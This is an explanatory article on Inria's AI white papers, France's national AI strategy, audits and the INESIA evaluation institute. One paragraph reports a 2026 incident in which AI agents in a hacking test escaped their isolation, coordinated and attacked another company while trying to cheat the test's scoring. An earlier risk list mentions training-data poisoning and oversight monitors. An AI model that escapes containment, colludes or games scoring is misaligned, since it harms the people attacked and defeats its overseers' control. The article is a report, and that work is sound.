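# Inria's white papers and reports on artificial intelligence and trustworthy AI

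## The first AI white paper, 2016

Inria is France's public research institute for computer science and applied mathematics. It published a white paper on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2016, a revised edition in 2021, and a policy paper in 2026 on agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out actions with some autonomy. Much of this writing concerns trustworthy AI, which developers can show with evidence to be reliable, safe, explainable and lawful. In 2018, Inria also began coordinating the research part of the French government's AI programme, so its views on risk have some influence on national policy.

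### Inria and its white papers

Inria's basic unit is the project-team, a group of researchers, university lecturers, doctoral students and engineers who gather around a leading scientist to pursue one scientific goal. A project-team lasts eight years on average and never more than twelve. Inria had more than 160 of them in eight research centres when it published its 2016 white paper, *Artificial Intelligence*. According to *Inteligencia Artificial* (Braunschweig, 2022), the Spanish translation of the revised edition, a typical team has 15 to 20 members, and Inria evaluates it after four years alongside teams in similar fields.

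Each Inria white paper surveys the challenges of a field and the work of Inria's teams on them. The AI white paper was number 1 in the series. It came from Inria's Strategic Technology Monitoring and Prospective Studies Unit, which helps set the institute's scientific direction and anticipates the effects of digital science on society and the economy. The choice of subject reflected events at the time. A Google DeepMind program had just beaten a top Go player, large companies were hiring AI scientists to run their laboratories, and well-known scientists were warning of the dangers. One chapter is titled "2016, the year of AI?".

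Bertrand Braunschweig, then director of Inria's research centre at Saclay, near Paris, coordinated the white paper. Forty-five researchers from Inria and its partners contributed through interviews, written text or both, and Peter Sturm, Inria's deputy scientific director, reviewed the result. More than half of the contributors led or co-led a project-team. Several of the team profiles are in the first person plural and are best read as the teams' own accounts of their aims. When Inria announced a workshop in April 2018 at which Braunschweig was to speak, the workshop's organisers called the white paper "cataloging work", which fairly describes most of it.

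The paper opens with a story about Sam, an office worker who has breakfast with a robot called Toi.Net. The robot fetches the sugar, reads out the news, checks a politician's claim about unemployment and finds Sam's pills when a bracelet reports abnormal blood pressure. Braunschweig and the contributors then assign each of the robot's acts to a branch of AI: finding the sugar shaker is vision, working out the steps to deliver the pills is planning, and remembering that Sam dislikes beauty contests is machine learning.

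The white paper formally divides the field using a hierarchy of keywords that Inria's team leaders had recently proposed. The hierarchy has eight branches, although Inria gave the number as seven. The chapters do not follow it exactly. They appear in decreasing order of Inria's investment, starting with the areas that had the most active teams and researchers. Inria added that this order did not reflect the quality of the teams.

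| Subfield, in order of Inria's investment | Teams profiled | Some of the challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 7 | Learning from scarce or unlabelled data; privacy; explanations |
| Signal analysis (vision and speech) | 6 | Very large volumes of data; video; combining image and sound |
| Knowledge representation and the semantic web | 6 | Joining data from many sources with different vocabularies |
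| Robotics and self-driving vehicles | 3 | Reading a situation from several sensors; reasoning under uncertainty |
| Neuroscience and cognition | 3 | Modelling how brains and children acquire skills |
| Language processing | 1 | Ambiguity; text that breaks grammar and spelling rules |
| Constraint programming | 1 | Solving large industrial planning problems quickly |

Two more teams, on music and on smart environments, did not fit under any of these headings. Language processing is sixth and has only one profile, although the chatbots and agents of the following decade grew out of that field. Inria expected the best results in language processing to come from combining statistical methods with hand-built linguistic knowledge. Across AI as a whole, Inria counted at least 431 journal articles and 959 conference papers published by its researchers between 2005 and 2015.

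The machine-learning chapter also includes a warning from TAO, a project-team at Saclay, that "irrational exuberance" about big data could end in a collapse of interest like the earlier "AI winter". TAO objected on scientific grounds that correlations cannot guide decisions. Children who have books at home get better marks, but sending books to every household would not raise marks if nothing else changed. A system that advises people on what to do needs a model of causes. The team proposed to treat detecting causes as a learning problem, training on several hundred cases for which the causal answer was already known.

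### Five generic challenges

Inria presented five challenges before the separate subfields because they affect AI as a whole. One was "situated AI", meaning systems that work in the real world. These systems must take in sensor data, determine their context, act, and keep their integrity as conditions change. This is hard for mobile robots, which must run for long periods without human help even though networks go down, sensors fail and measurements have error margins. LARSEN, a project-team in Nancy, was working on trial-and-error algorithms that would let a damaged robot find another way to do its task in about a dozen attempts.

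The challenge of the human in the loop concerns explanation, which the white paper explicitly links to trust. People who cannot understand why a system made a decision will have little trust in it and will not accept it. In the machine-learning chapter, Inria added that an explanation might link the result to the input data or to intermediate representations inside the model, with a level of confidence where appropriate. GRAPHIK, a Montpellier team that works on knowledge representation, held that users need explanations to control a system as well as to trust it, and that explanation becomes an ethical matter once automated decisions affect people. LINKMEDIA, in Rennes, warned that malicious users will tamper with data to bias a system in their favour. The machine learning of the time coped poorly with such tampering, and explanation does not remove the problem.

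AI developers need to be open to other disciplines because an AI component is usually part of a larger system. They need specialists in networks, visualisation or software verification, and also psychologists, biologists and mathematicians who contribute ideas to AI itself. Because AI affects the economy and daily life, Inria also considered work with economists, lawyers and environmental scientists mandatory. Most AI systems of 2016 did one thing well and little else, whereas a robot has to multitask by memorising facts, learning concepts, acting and dealing with people all at once.

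### Validation and certification

The remaining challenge, validating mission-critical systems, bears most directly on trustworthy AI. These are systems whose failure can kill people or bring down an essential service, so they must be certified or otherwise suitably validated before use. Inria pointed out that this is difficult even for conventional software, although usable tools exist, some of them from its own project-teams. It called applying those tools to complex AI systems "an overwhelming undertaking", but one that was unavoidable for using AI in aircraft, nuclear power plants or hospitals.

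Inria saw a conflict between this challenge and the others. The more a system adapts, handles many tasks and responds to its users, the harder it is to validate. A program that keeps learning after release is no longer quite the program that engineers tested, and a system that works with people has to behave well whatever those people might do. The 2016 text does not separate validation from certification. In the revised edition, Braunschweig wrote that validation compares a system with its own specifications, while certification also needs external norms and standards, and that work on such standards for AI had only just begun.

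Good average performance is not enough when errors have serious consequences. In the chapter on vision, Inria noted that 99.9% precision is too low for critical work on millions of images, since people would need hours to check the remaining 0.1%. SEQUEL, a team in Lille that studied learning from data arriving over time, listed performance guarantees among its main research questions. It wanted to know how wrong a prediction could be, and considered the answer essential for any system that controls something real.

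Inria named no team under the heading of validation and certification, but CHROMA, a Grenoble team in the robotics chapter, soon took up the problem. CHROMA designs algorithms that let robots and vehicles move among people. Its members worked with colleagues in Rennes and at the car maker Renault on a method for testing self-driving systems, published in *Statistical Model Checking Applied on Perception and Decision-making Systems for Autonomous Driving* (Quilbeuf, Barbier and colleagues, 2018). They developed it because car makers must validate a system strictly before they sell it, but their existing methods do not suit software that reasons with probabilities. Road tests are expensive and sometimes impossible.

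Statistical model checking replaces a proof about all possible behaviour with an estimate from many runs. Engineers first write a requirement as a temporal property, a statement about how a run unfolds over time, for example that the car always detects a crossing vehicle at least two seconds before a possible collision. They then run the system many times in varied scenarios, and a program checks each run against the property. The share of runs that satisfy it is an estimate of the true probability of success. Making ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) independent runs is enough to bring the estimate within a margin ε of that probability, with a chance of error of at most δ. For a margin of one percentage point and a 5% chance of error, that is about 18,400 runs. This number doesn't depend on the system's internal complexity, so the technique suits software that nobody can analyse line by line.

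Quilbeuf and colleagues expressed their requirements as key performance indicators built from measurable quantities, and applied the method to a decision-making system and to CMCDOT, which estimates which parts of the space around a vehicle are occupied and how they are moving. Two limits of the method matter for certification. An estimate from simulation is only as good as the simulator and the choice of scenarios, and rare accidents require far more runs. After 18,400 runs without a failure, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 6,000. CHROMA continued in this direction with CONVECS, another Inria team. The two teams supervised Horel's doctoral project, *Validation of the Perception Components of Autonomous Vehicles*, which combined simulated scenarios with trials at a dedicated test site, as part of an effort to build a platform for the official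 approval of self-driving vehicles.

### The debates about AI

The white paper has a short chapter on the dangers of AI. It begins with the technological singularity, the hypothesis that a machine able to improve its own design would set off a runaway series of ever more capable machines that humans could neither understand nor control. Inria took its definition from Wikipedia and noted that the idea's advocates are close to transhumanism, a movement that wants to enhance human abilities through technology. Inria did not estimate how likely a singularity is.

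In 2015, at the opening of IJCAI, a major AI conference, thousands of people backed an open letter calling for a ban on weapons able to operate beyond human control. The signatories included the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and some of the Inria researchers who contributed to the white paper. The chapter also discusses high-frequency trading (with the stock market's "Flash Crash" of 2010 as its example), data mining that exposes private facts by linking records, and unemployment.

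Inria itself warned that developers might build only the profitable parts of intelligence, because optimisation and data mining bring quick returns while moral behaviour and respect for people may bring none. If performance is the only goal, it said, the result could be large-scale disasters in which "tireless and shameless artificial agents" manipulate their users. Inria proposed broader research as the remedy, but admitted elsewhere in the paper that this was a long way off. AI research could not yet address, for example, whether a robot on its way to buy milk should stop to help a person in mortal danger.

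For an order of priorities Inria turned to an article by two American computer scientists, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), in *Rise of Concerns About AI*, who named five kinds of near-term risk:

- **Bugs.** Engineers test autopilot and spacecraft software with great care, and AI needs the same treatment. It is harder to guarantee the behaviour of a system that has learned from data, or of any system in a situation its designers did not foresee. Dietterich and Horvitz suggested a monitoring layer that watches the system's actions, checks them against the designer's intentions, and steps in or raises an alarm.
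- **Cyberattacks.** Besides the usual weaknesses of software, AI has new ones. An attacker could change a system's behaviour by manipulating its training data or the preferences written into it.
- **The Sorcerer's Apprentice.** A passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and it drives at 125 miles an hour. The system has to work out what people intend, and to stop and ask when it is unsure.
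- **Shared autonomy.** Control sometimes has to pass quickly between machine and person. Airline accidents have followed when pilots took over from an autopilot without a clear picture of the situation.
- **Socioeconomic effects.** Automation appeared to be partly responsible for the growing gap between output per head and median wages, a problem that calls for economic policy more than for computer science.

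Loss of human control is not among the five. In its summary, Inria wrote that Dietterich and Horvitz "recognise" that researchers should pay it moderate attention, because it is not critical in the foreseeable future. The verb implies that Inria agreed, and Inria added no reservation. In their article, Dietterich and Horvitz thought that an intelligence explosion ran counter to what computer scientists know about computational complexity, the study of how much computation a problem requires. As they grow, many problems in learning and reasoning require so much computation that a cleverer program cannot simply avoid it. Dietterich and Horvitz also saw surprisingly little progress towards general intelligence. They did not regard this as conclusive, since nobody had formally examined the possibility of an intelligence explosion and systems that design themselves might still make large jumps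 in ability.

Inria's version is milder than the original. Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that computer scientists "must continue to investigate and address" loss of control even if they judge the risk very small and remote, and they called for deeper study of how even a temporary loss might happen. They also warned that even an autonomous system of modest ability could do great harm if it had access to financial markets, weapons or equipment for making biological molecules without careful supervision. Inria left this argument out, though it is their article's best reason for treating control as a present-day engineering problem.

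The 2016 call for only moderate attention is now out of date. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that the American company OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another during a hacking test found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another AI company, Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an inquiry for the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the attack arose mainly because the agents were trying to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat it.

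### CERNA and COERLE

The chapter closes with Inria's work on ethics, which Inria said it had begun long before the threats of AI became a topic of scientific debate. It names two bodies, one of them CERNA, a think tank on the ethics of research in digital science and technology. Inria helped to create CERNA, which is part of Allistene, an alliance of French research organisations in that field. CERNA deals with whole areas of research and publishes recommendations, first on robotics and later, as Braunschweig recorded in the revised edition, on good practice in machine learning.

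COERLE, the Operational Committee for the Evaluation of Legal and Ethical Risks, is Inria's own committee. Its members, who are Inria scientists and outside contributors, examine research projects case by case. They help a team identify the legal and ethical risks of its project and decide whether the project needs supervision. As Inria described them, neither body was responsible for testing finished AI systems. France had no national institute for that work until 2025, when the government launched INESIA.

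## The national AI strategy and the revised white paper, 2017 to 2024

In 2017 the French state began to prepare a national AI strategy, and people who had worked on Inria's white paper advised it. That year Braunschweig gave evidence to OPECST, the parliamentary office that assesses scientific and technological choices, and took part in France IA, a consultation started by Axelle Lemaire, then the junior minister for digital affairs. Marc Schoenauer, an Inria research director who had contributed to the white paper, joined a mission on AI strategy led by the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani. Prime Minister Édouard Philippe commissioned the mission, which ran from 8 September 2017 to 8 March 2018.

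### The Villani report

Villani (2018) named six members of the mission. Four worked for the National Digital Council, a government advisory body, and one was a defence engineer. The sixth, Schoenauer, was the only research scientist apart from Villani. Schoenauer co-led TAU, the successor to the Saclay team that had warned of "irrational exuberance" in 2016.

The white paper's own influence on the mission is harder to show. In the foreword, Villani lists the sources from which the work began, including France IA, the OPECST report and a study by CNIL, the data protection authority, on the ethics of algorithms. The white paper is not on the list. Its ideas may have reached the mission through Schoenauer, or through the two bodies that Braunschweig had advised, but the shared personnel do not prove that they did.

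The content doesn't settle the matter either. Like Inria in 2016, Villani wanted more research on explaining AI decisions, but CNIL and many others were working on similar questions, so the agreement needs no special explanation. Villani also proposed audits of AI systems, evaluation by citizens and compulsory discrimination assessments before a system goes into use. These were policy proposals, whereas the white paper mainly surveyed research problems. Inria later contributed to auditing through RegalIA, a pilot project in which public researchers supported PEReN, the government unit that analyses how digital platforms work.

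Villani's main proposal for research was a network of interdisciplinary AI institutes with a national coordinator. On 29 March 2018, three weeks after the mission ended, President Emmanuel Macron announced a national research programme that Inria would coordinate.

### What Inria received in 2018

The government published the details on 28 November 2018. In *Stratégie nationale de recherche en IA* (2018), the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche aimed to keep France permanently among the top five countries in AI expertise and to make it the European leader in AI research. Inria was to propose actions, coordinate the bodies that carried them out and give scientific advice across the whole strategy. It was also to run the network of institutes, develop international cooperation and help researchers start companies. It had to set up a programme directorate and two committees,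 and report to ministers every year.

| Instrument | Total planned to 2022 (€ million) | French state's share (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Network of interdisciplinary institutes | 300 | 200 |
| Attracting and supporting researchers | 80 | 70 |
| Cooperation, including a joint strategy with Germany | 115 | 115 |
| Computing | 198 | 115 |
| Research with companies | 130 | 65 |
| Grand challenges | 200 | 100 |
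| **Total** | **1,023** | **665** |

Inria coordinated this programme without controlling most of the money. The national research funding agency, ANR, ran the competitions, and an international jury chose the institutes. *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by France's audit office, the Cour des comptes, dates Inria's formal appointment to June 2019. It counts more than twenty bodies directly involved in the strategy's first phase. Their functions were not always explicitly defined.

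The jury selected four institutes, in Paris, Nice, Grenoble and Toulouse, which together hold 150 research chairs. Inria initially hosted the Paris institute, PRAIRIE, the largest with 48 chairs. The state also opened Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris that researchers can use for free if they publish their results. Its capacity grew from 16 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion operations per second) in 2019 to 37 by June 2022, but demand exceeded supply after every extension.

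### The second edition of the white paper

The revised white paper appeared in 2021 and runs to 154 pages. By then Braunschweig was directing the coordination of the national programme, and two colleagues from the same office also contributed. New chapters cover Inria's place in the national strategy and European and international cooperation. The chapter on the national strategy is not an independent assessment, because the people describing the programme were also running it.

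The edition credits 74 contributors, of whom only 23 had worked on the first. Inria had grown from more than 160 project-teams to more than 200. Sam and the robot Toi.Net are back, but a history of the deep-learning decade replaces the chapter on 2016 as the year of AI. The survey of research also has a different shape, as the page counts from the Spanish translation make clear:

| Subject | Position in 2016 | Position in 2021 | Pages in 2021 |
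|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 1 | 1 | 36 |
| Vision and speech | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Language processing | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Knowledge representation and the semantic web | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| Robotics and self-driving vehicles | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| Neuroscience and cognition | 5 | 6 | 14 |
| Constraint programming (2016), optimisation (2021) | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Interaction between people and computers | none | 8 | 18 |

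The chapter on interaction is the largest addition. At least eight of the new contributors came from teams that design interfaces or visualise data. In 2016 Inria had treated the human in the loop mainly as a reason to make systems explainable, but in 2021 it gave the subject as much space as vision and speech.

Language processing moved up three places but still had by far the shortest chapter. The chapter's length was a poor guide to the field's importance after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, though Inria was hardly alone in underestimating it. French public research did produce a large language model in those years, the BigScience project's Bloom, which according to the Cour des comptes performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-3. Nobody turned Bloom into a product comparable to ChatGPT, because the project lacked strong governance and a group of companies ready to fund the next step.

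Braunschweig also repeated a forecast from Inria's 2018 white paper on self-driving vehicles. Fawzi Nashashibi, the paper's main author, did not expect fully autonomous cars before 2040, and then only in suburban areas and city trials. The forecast was too cautious, since Waymo already runs a commercial driverless car service in several US cities.

### Trust in the 2021 edition

The edition's clearest step forward on verification is the distinction between validation and certification. The history chapter gives a reason why both are hard. AI had by then beaten strong players at poker and at video games that hide part of the situation. Braunschweig pointed out that even these games take place in a known universe. A player can't see what the opponent will do, but the possible actions are finite and the probabilities are known. The real world generally presents an infinite number of situations,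 which makes it much harder for a system to generalise from what it has learned. AI systems now handle open-ended tasks far better than they did in 2021, but no test can cover every situation, so a good test score is still not enough to establish that a system is robust in unfamiliar conditions.

Two of the new contributors led Inria projects on other aspects of trust. Elisa Fromont, in Rennes, headed HYAIAI (hybrid approaches to interpretable AI), which worked on explainability by combining accurate but opaque neural networks with models that people can read, such as sets of rules. Aurélien Bellet, in Lille, headed FLAMED, which dealt with privacy in medical data.

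FLAMED used federated learning, a way for several hospitals to train one model without pooling their patients' records. In the standard version, a central server sends every hospital the same initial model. Each hospital improves the model on its own records and returns only the new parameters, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. The server then averages them, giving more weight to hospitals with more patients:

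w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + n_K w_K) / n

Here w_k is the parameter from hospital k, n_k is its number of patients and n is the total. Suppose three hospitals with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 patients return values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for one parameter. The new shared value is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.44. The server sends this value back, and the cycle repeats until the model stops improving.

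The records never leave the hospitals, but this alone does not guarantee privacy, because an attacker can sometimes infer facts about individual patients from the parameters. A common remedy is to add random noise to them. Differential privacy is the usual measure of the resulting protection. Take two sets of records, D and D′, that differ by one patient. A training procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

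Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one patient changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.11, so an observer learns very little about whether that patient took part. With ε = 1, the factor can reach about 2.72, and the protection is much weaker.

Stronger privacy can weaken other aspects of trust. A smaller ε requires more noise, which makes the model less accurate. Accuracy tends to fall most for patients with rare conditions or from small minorities, because there are fewer records over which the noise can average out, and this makes the model less fair. Robustness can suffer too, because it is hard to detect whether a participant has tampered with records that the server never receives. A developer therefore can't maximise every aspect of trust at once, and has to show which balance is right for a given use.

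The state had chosen a centralised approach to the same problem, the Health Data Hub, which was meant to give researchers access to the health data of everyone treated in France. The decision to store the data with an American cloud company caused a dispute over sovereignty and privacy, and in January 2022 the government gave up asking CNIL for permission to copy the main databases. In 2025 the Cour des comptes recommended exploring federated approaches and warned that a centralised approach could quickly become obsolete in health care.

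### The grand challenge and Confiance.ai

The only item in the 2018 plan devoted by name to trust was a "grand challenge", a state programme for breakthrough innovation. The government's Innovation Council launched it in July 2018, asking how to secure and certify systems that use AI and make them reliable. It launched a second challenge, on medical diagnosis, at the same time. The Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche put the budget of each at about €30 million over three years, or about 3% of the planned total of €1,023 million.

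The challenge addressed the problem of mission-critical systems that Inria had set out in 2016, and funded three kinds of work. Prissma dealt with the safety and security of self-driving vehicles. Afnor, the French standards association, coordinated an effort to bring more companies into the European and international bodies that write AI standards. Confiance.ai built software tools that manufacturers could use to check and document their AI systems.

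Inria was a founding partner of Confiance.ai, alongside the public research organisation CEA and companies such as Airbus, Renault and Thales. Braunschweig became its scientific coordinator after leaving Inria. The programme had other owners and an industrial purpose, so its output should not count as Inria's own. It put more than a hundred software components online, and in October 2022 it published its first white paper, on trustworthy AI in critical systems.

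The Cour des comptes noted that the components varied in maturity, and their number alone is little indication of how many manufacturers rely on them. The auditors also found that both grand challenges lost momentum when the people in charge left. They found that the state then kept incomplete records of funding and results, which is a serious weakness in a programme about evidence.

In "Challenges IA", another state programme, companies and public bodies sponsored start-ups to solve problems for them with AI. The economy ministry found that sponsors adopted the technology in only about one case in ten, because nobody had rigorously evaluated its robustness for the intended use.

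### The joint research programme and the Programme Agency

France 2030, the state's €54 billion investment plan, funded the second phase of the strategy. This phase included a joint AI research programme, which Inria has led since 2024 with CEA and CNRS, the national centre for scientific research. The programme has €73 million over six years and supports nine projects involving more than 50 teams. Its three themes are AI that needs little energy or runs on small devices, trustworthy and distributed AI, and the mathematical foundations of AI.

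The government announced the programme in November 2021 but did not commit the first funds until October 2023. Its themes still reflected the priorities of 2021 and, despite a wide consultation of scientists, did not include generative AI. According to the Cour des comptes, work on trust was meant to control "le risque d'emballement" (the risk of a runaway). The auditors did not define the term. If it refers to AI escaping human control, it marks a change from 2016, when Inria relayed advice that this risk deserved only moderate attention.

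By 2025 the programme had involved 150 researchers, recruited 150 doctoral students and produced nearly 90 accepted conference papers, two-thirds of them at leading conferences. These figures show respectable scientific activity for an early stage, but it will take longer to see whether the work on trust makes any deployed system safer.

In January 2024, after preparations that began in 2021, the government created a digital Programme Agency within Inria to bring universities, research organisations and companies together around national programmes. In April 2024 it renewed Inria's role as coordinator of AI research and extended it to higher education in AI. Since autumn 2024 Inria has held monthly meetings of a strategic committee for both areas, as the auditors had recommended in 2023 so that others would share in the decisions. The Cour examined programme agencies in a separate study for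 the finance committee of the National Assembly, *Les agences de programmes* (2025).

### The audit of November 2025

The Cour des comptes judged that the strategy had succeeded best in research. It thought the first phase had kept France from falling behind and had begun to organise a field that universities had not previously treated as a separate discipline. France rose from thirteenth to fifth place in the Global AI Index within a year, and it has more than 4,000 AI researchers. The auditors also saw real progress on trust, citing European test facilities for AI and the launch of INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security. The ranking also reflects private investment and talent, so it does not measure how much the strategy or Inria contributed to the rise. The auditors thought it too early to judge the lasting effects of the second phase.

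Spending repeatedly fell short of the announcements:

| | First phase, 2018–2022 | Second phase, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State money first announced or planned | €1.5 billion | €1.5 billion |
| Final budget | no reliable figure | €1,055 million |
| Committed | about €1,272 million | €830 million by June 2025 |
| Paid out | no reliable figure | €289 million by June 2025 |

Research fared better than the strategy as a whole. In the first phase, the state committed €588 million to research, against €445 million planned, but none of the €128 million planned for university teaching below doctoral level. In the second phase, research and higher education received 65% of the budget. Helping companies adopt AI received 1%, although the phase's main aim was to spread AI through the economy.

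Delays also weakened the research programme. The state announced a new network of nine university centres, the AI Clusters, in November 2021 and committed the money three years later. By then it had cut the centres' funding from €450 million to €360 million and their duration from seven years to five. Most of the grants pay for temporary posts, which suits neither permanent teaching nor long-term research.

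The auditors criticised the state for launching the second and third phases without thoroughly evaluating the earlier work. The national coordinator had little support beyond a deputy, and the division of work between the coordinator, Inria and ANR remained unclear. The Cour therefore proposed a general secretariat for AI under the prime minister, with its own budget and authority over the other bodies. Inria would take on a larger role, with its Programme Agency running training, research and innovation under the secretariat. The auditors addressed nine of their ten recommendations to Inria among others, including one to carry out and continue France's commitments on trustworthy AI.

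The Cour lets ministers and the organisations concerned respond to a draft, and publishes their replies in an annex. The audit also led to a written parliamentary question to the minister for AI, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, in which Antoine Valentin contrasted the auditors' findings with the government's claim that France is a leading AI power and with the €109 billion of investment announced in 2025. Most of that sum is private money for data centres, so it does little to fill the gaps in public research, training and evaluation that the auditors described.

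## Inria's part in INESIA, 2025 and 2026

INESIA is a national institute without legal personality that brings together the work of Inria and three other public bodies. Clara Chappaz, then the junior minister for AI, inaugurated it on 31 January 2025, a week before an international AI summit in Paris. The auditors counted its launch as progress on trust.

According to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025), the economy ministry said France created INESIA because it wanted its economy to adopt AI and needed tools to guarantee the technology's security in sensitive areas such as medicine, education, industry and information. The launch followed the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, in which France, the European Union and several other countries set priorities for safe, innovative and inclusive AI.

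### Four members and two supervisors

Two government bodies steer INESIA. The general secretariat for defence and national security (SGDSN) belongs to the prime minister's office, as Indiplomacy noted, and the directorate for enterprise (DGE) belongs to the economy ministry. INESIA's four members do the technical work.

| Member | Field | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Inria | Research in computer science and applied mathematics | Leads the research programme on evaluation; audits platforms' algorithms |
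| ANSSI | Cybersecurity | Analyses attacks on AI systems and advises on protection |
| LNE | Measurement and testing | Tests AI systems for language, images and robotics |
| PEReN | Digital regulation | Gives the state technical expertise on digital platforms |

LNE has the longest record in testing. LNE (2025) counted more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over more than 15 years. In October 2026, ANSSI published *Sécuriser un système IA agentique*, a short guide to good practice for securing AI agents, aimed mainly at cybersecurity professionals.

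INESIA has no legal personality, so it cannot hire staff, sign contracts or go to court in its own name, and its members have to do these things for it. But the arrangement let work begin quickly. In Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025), Fabien Le Voyer, who directs Inria's AI programme, said that Inria had held separate agreements with LNE, PEReN and ANSSI for several years. The four had been working on evaluation for more than a year when the government gave them a common name and strategy.

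The members describe INESIA's purpose a little differently. LNE lists three missions: evaluating the reliability and performance of models, securing advanced models, and supporting regulation. Le Voyer also lists evaluation and regulation, but puts first a research programme that Inria would lead with scientists from across the country.

That programme sets Inria apart from the other members. LNE can measure a property once a sound test for it exists, and ANSSI can advise on known kinds of attack, but many properties of recent AI systems have no sound test yet. Karteek Alahari, Inria's deputy scientific director for AI, said in the same interview that research teams around the world were studying evaluation "without an organized movement", while new models appeared every month. Inria can assign its own project-teams to such a problem and, through its Programme Agency, bring in universities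 and other research organisations.

### RegalIA and auditing from outside

Inria also brought experience of examining systems that their owners keep closed. Since 2020, RegalIA, led by Benoît Rottembourg, has developed algorithms, data sets and software to identify how large platforms such as Amazon, Booking.com and Airbnb set prices and rank offers. It works with PEReN, and public authorities including the Cour des comptes have asked for its expertise.

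Outside auditors treat the platform's algorithm as a closed box. They control the inputs, record the outputs, and infer the algorithm's behaviour from how the outputs change with the inputs. Suppose a regulator suspects that a hotel-booking site charges people more when they search on a phone than on a computer. A typical audit would go as follows.

1. The auditors turn the suspicion into a measurable claim: the same room, on the same dates and at the same moment, costs more on a phone.
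2. They create pairs of test users who differ only in their device. Location, language, browsing history and account status all have to match.
3. Both users in a pair send the same search at the same time. The auditors repeat this for many cities and dates, and software records the prices and the conditions attached to each room.
4. They also run control pairs, in which both users have identical computers. Prices can differ even here, because rooms sell out and sites run experiments on their visitors.
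5. They calculate the average price difference and its margin of error, and compare the result with the control pairs.
6. They look for innocent explanations, such as a discount that any phone user can decline, and repeat the test before the regulator confronts the company.

The calculation in the fifth step is short. If n pairs show an average difference d, and the differences have a standard deviation s, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

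d ± 1.96 × s / √n

With 400 pairs, an average difference of €2.40 and a standard deviation of €12, the interval runs from €1.22 to €3.58, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. If the control pairs differ by only €0.10 on average, with the same spread, their interval includes zero, as it should.

The auditors also need to decide in advance how many searches to make. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ, they need about 7.84 × s² / δ² pairs. In this example, that means about 280 pairs for a difference of €2 and 1,130 for a difference of €1. Halving δ quadruples the number of pairs needed, and a platform may block test users who send too many searches.

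Ranking is harder to audit than price. If a marketplace lists its own products above rivals' products, it may be favouring them, or they may be cheaper, better reviewed or quicker to arrive. Auditors can compare products that match on these points, but the platform has information they lack, such as how often customers return each item. An outside audit can therefore show a pattern more easily than explain it. It also fails if the platform recognises the test users and treats them better than real customers.

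The same approach works for language models. An evaluator can repeatedly send a model two job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the answers. RegalIA began with shopping and travel sites, but its experience is also useful for INESIA's work on AI models.

### From legal duties to tests

Le Voyer saw INESIA as France's contribution to the international network of AI safety institutes, with "a major difference" in scope. INESIA works within the EU's AI Act, covers every kind of system the Act regulates, including simple ones, and examines more than their security. The European Commission also belongs to the network and works under the same law, so INESIA differs mainly from institutes outside the EU.

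He promised metrics, methods and test protocols for all of Articles 8 to 15 of the Act. These articles set requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Developers must manage risks, control the quality of their data, document the system and keep records of its operation. They must also give users enough information, make human oversight possible, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

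Evaluators still have to decide much of what "appropriate" means. An engineer can measure how accurately a system reads clear X-rays and how much its accuracy falls on blurred ones. The Act does not specify how blurred the images should be or how large a fall is acceptable. Someone has to choose both, and the choice will depend on whether a doctor checks the result. Braunschweig described this gap between validation and certification in 2021, and INESIA's tests alone cannot close it.

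Human oversight is harder still to turn into a test. A developer can provide a stop button, but a tired or overconfident user may never press it. At OPECST's parliamentary hearing in April 2026, *Où va l'IA* (2026), the roboticist Raja Chatila, a member of the office's scientific council, warned that statistical models can mix true and false statements in ways that people cannot separate. He said that human control is the usual answer but may not always be possible. A useful test of oversight would have to measure whether people notice the system's mistakes, which requires experiments with people as well as software.

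INESIA's members also planned to compare how well AI models perform in French. For the 2025 summit, Inria and LNE were preparing a public leaderboard ranking models by their test results, with the government's AI coordination team, the AI company Hugging Face and GENCI, which provides researchers with supercomputers. One of the tests would draw on questions from the baccalauréat, the French school-leaving exam.

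Such a test is needed because a model that does well in English may do worse in French. But past exam papers are easy to find online, so a model may have been trained on the answers. Small differences between models' scores can also be due to luck. If two models score 80% and 83% on separate samples of 500 questions, the margin of error on the difference is nearly five percentage points. Giving both models the same questions usually narrows the margin.

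Alahari's own example of what users need to know was that DeepSeek, a Chinese model that had just attracted attention for its low cost, removed information about the Tiananmen Square protests from its answers. Exam scores and tests of hacking ability would not reveal this kind of omission.

### Tests with other countries

The international network grew out of the late 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom. Its members include France, the European Commission, Canada, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Le Voyer described joint experiments in which the institutes share methods, apply the same benchmarks to a set of models and interpret the results together. He said that evaluators from different cultures can learn from one another about bias in particular.

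Joint testing is useful because a safeguard that works in one language may fail in another. Evaluators often use a second AI model to judge thousands of answers, since people would take too long. Patrick Pérez, who heads the Paris research laboratory Kyutai, told the OPECST hearing that such automated evaluation was progress because it relieves people of tedious and sometimes badly paid work. But the judging model may be more reliable in some languages than in others, which makes joint testing easy to get wrong.

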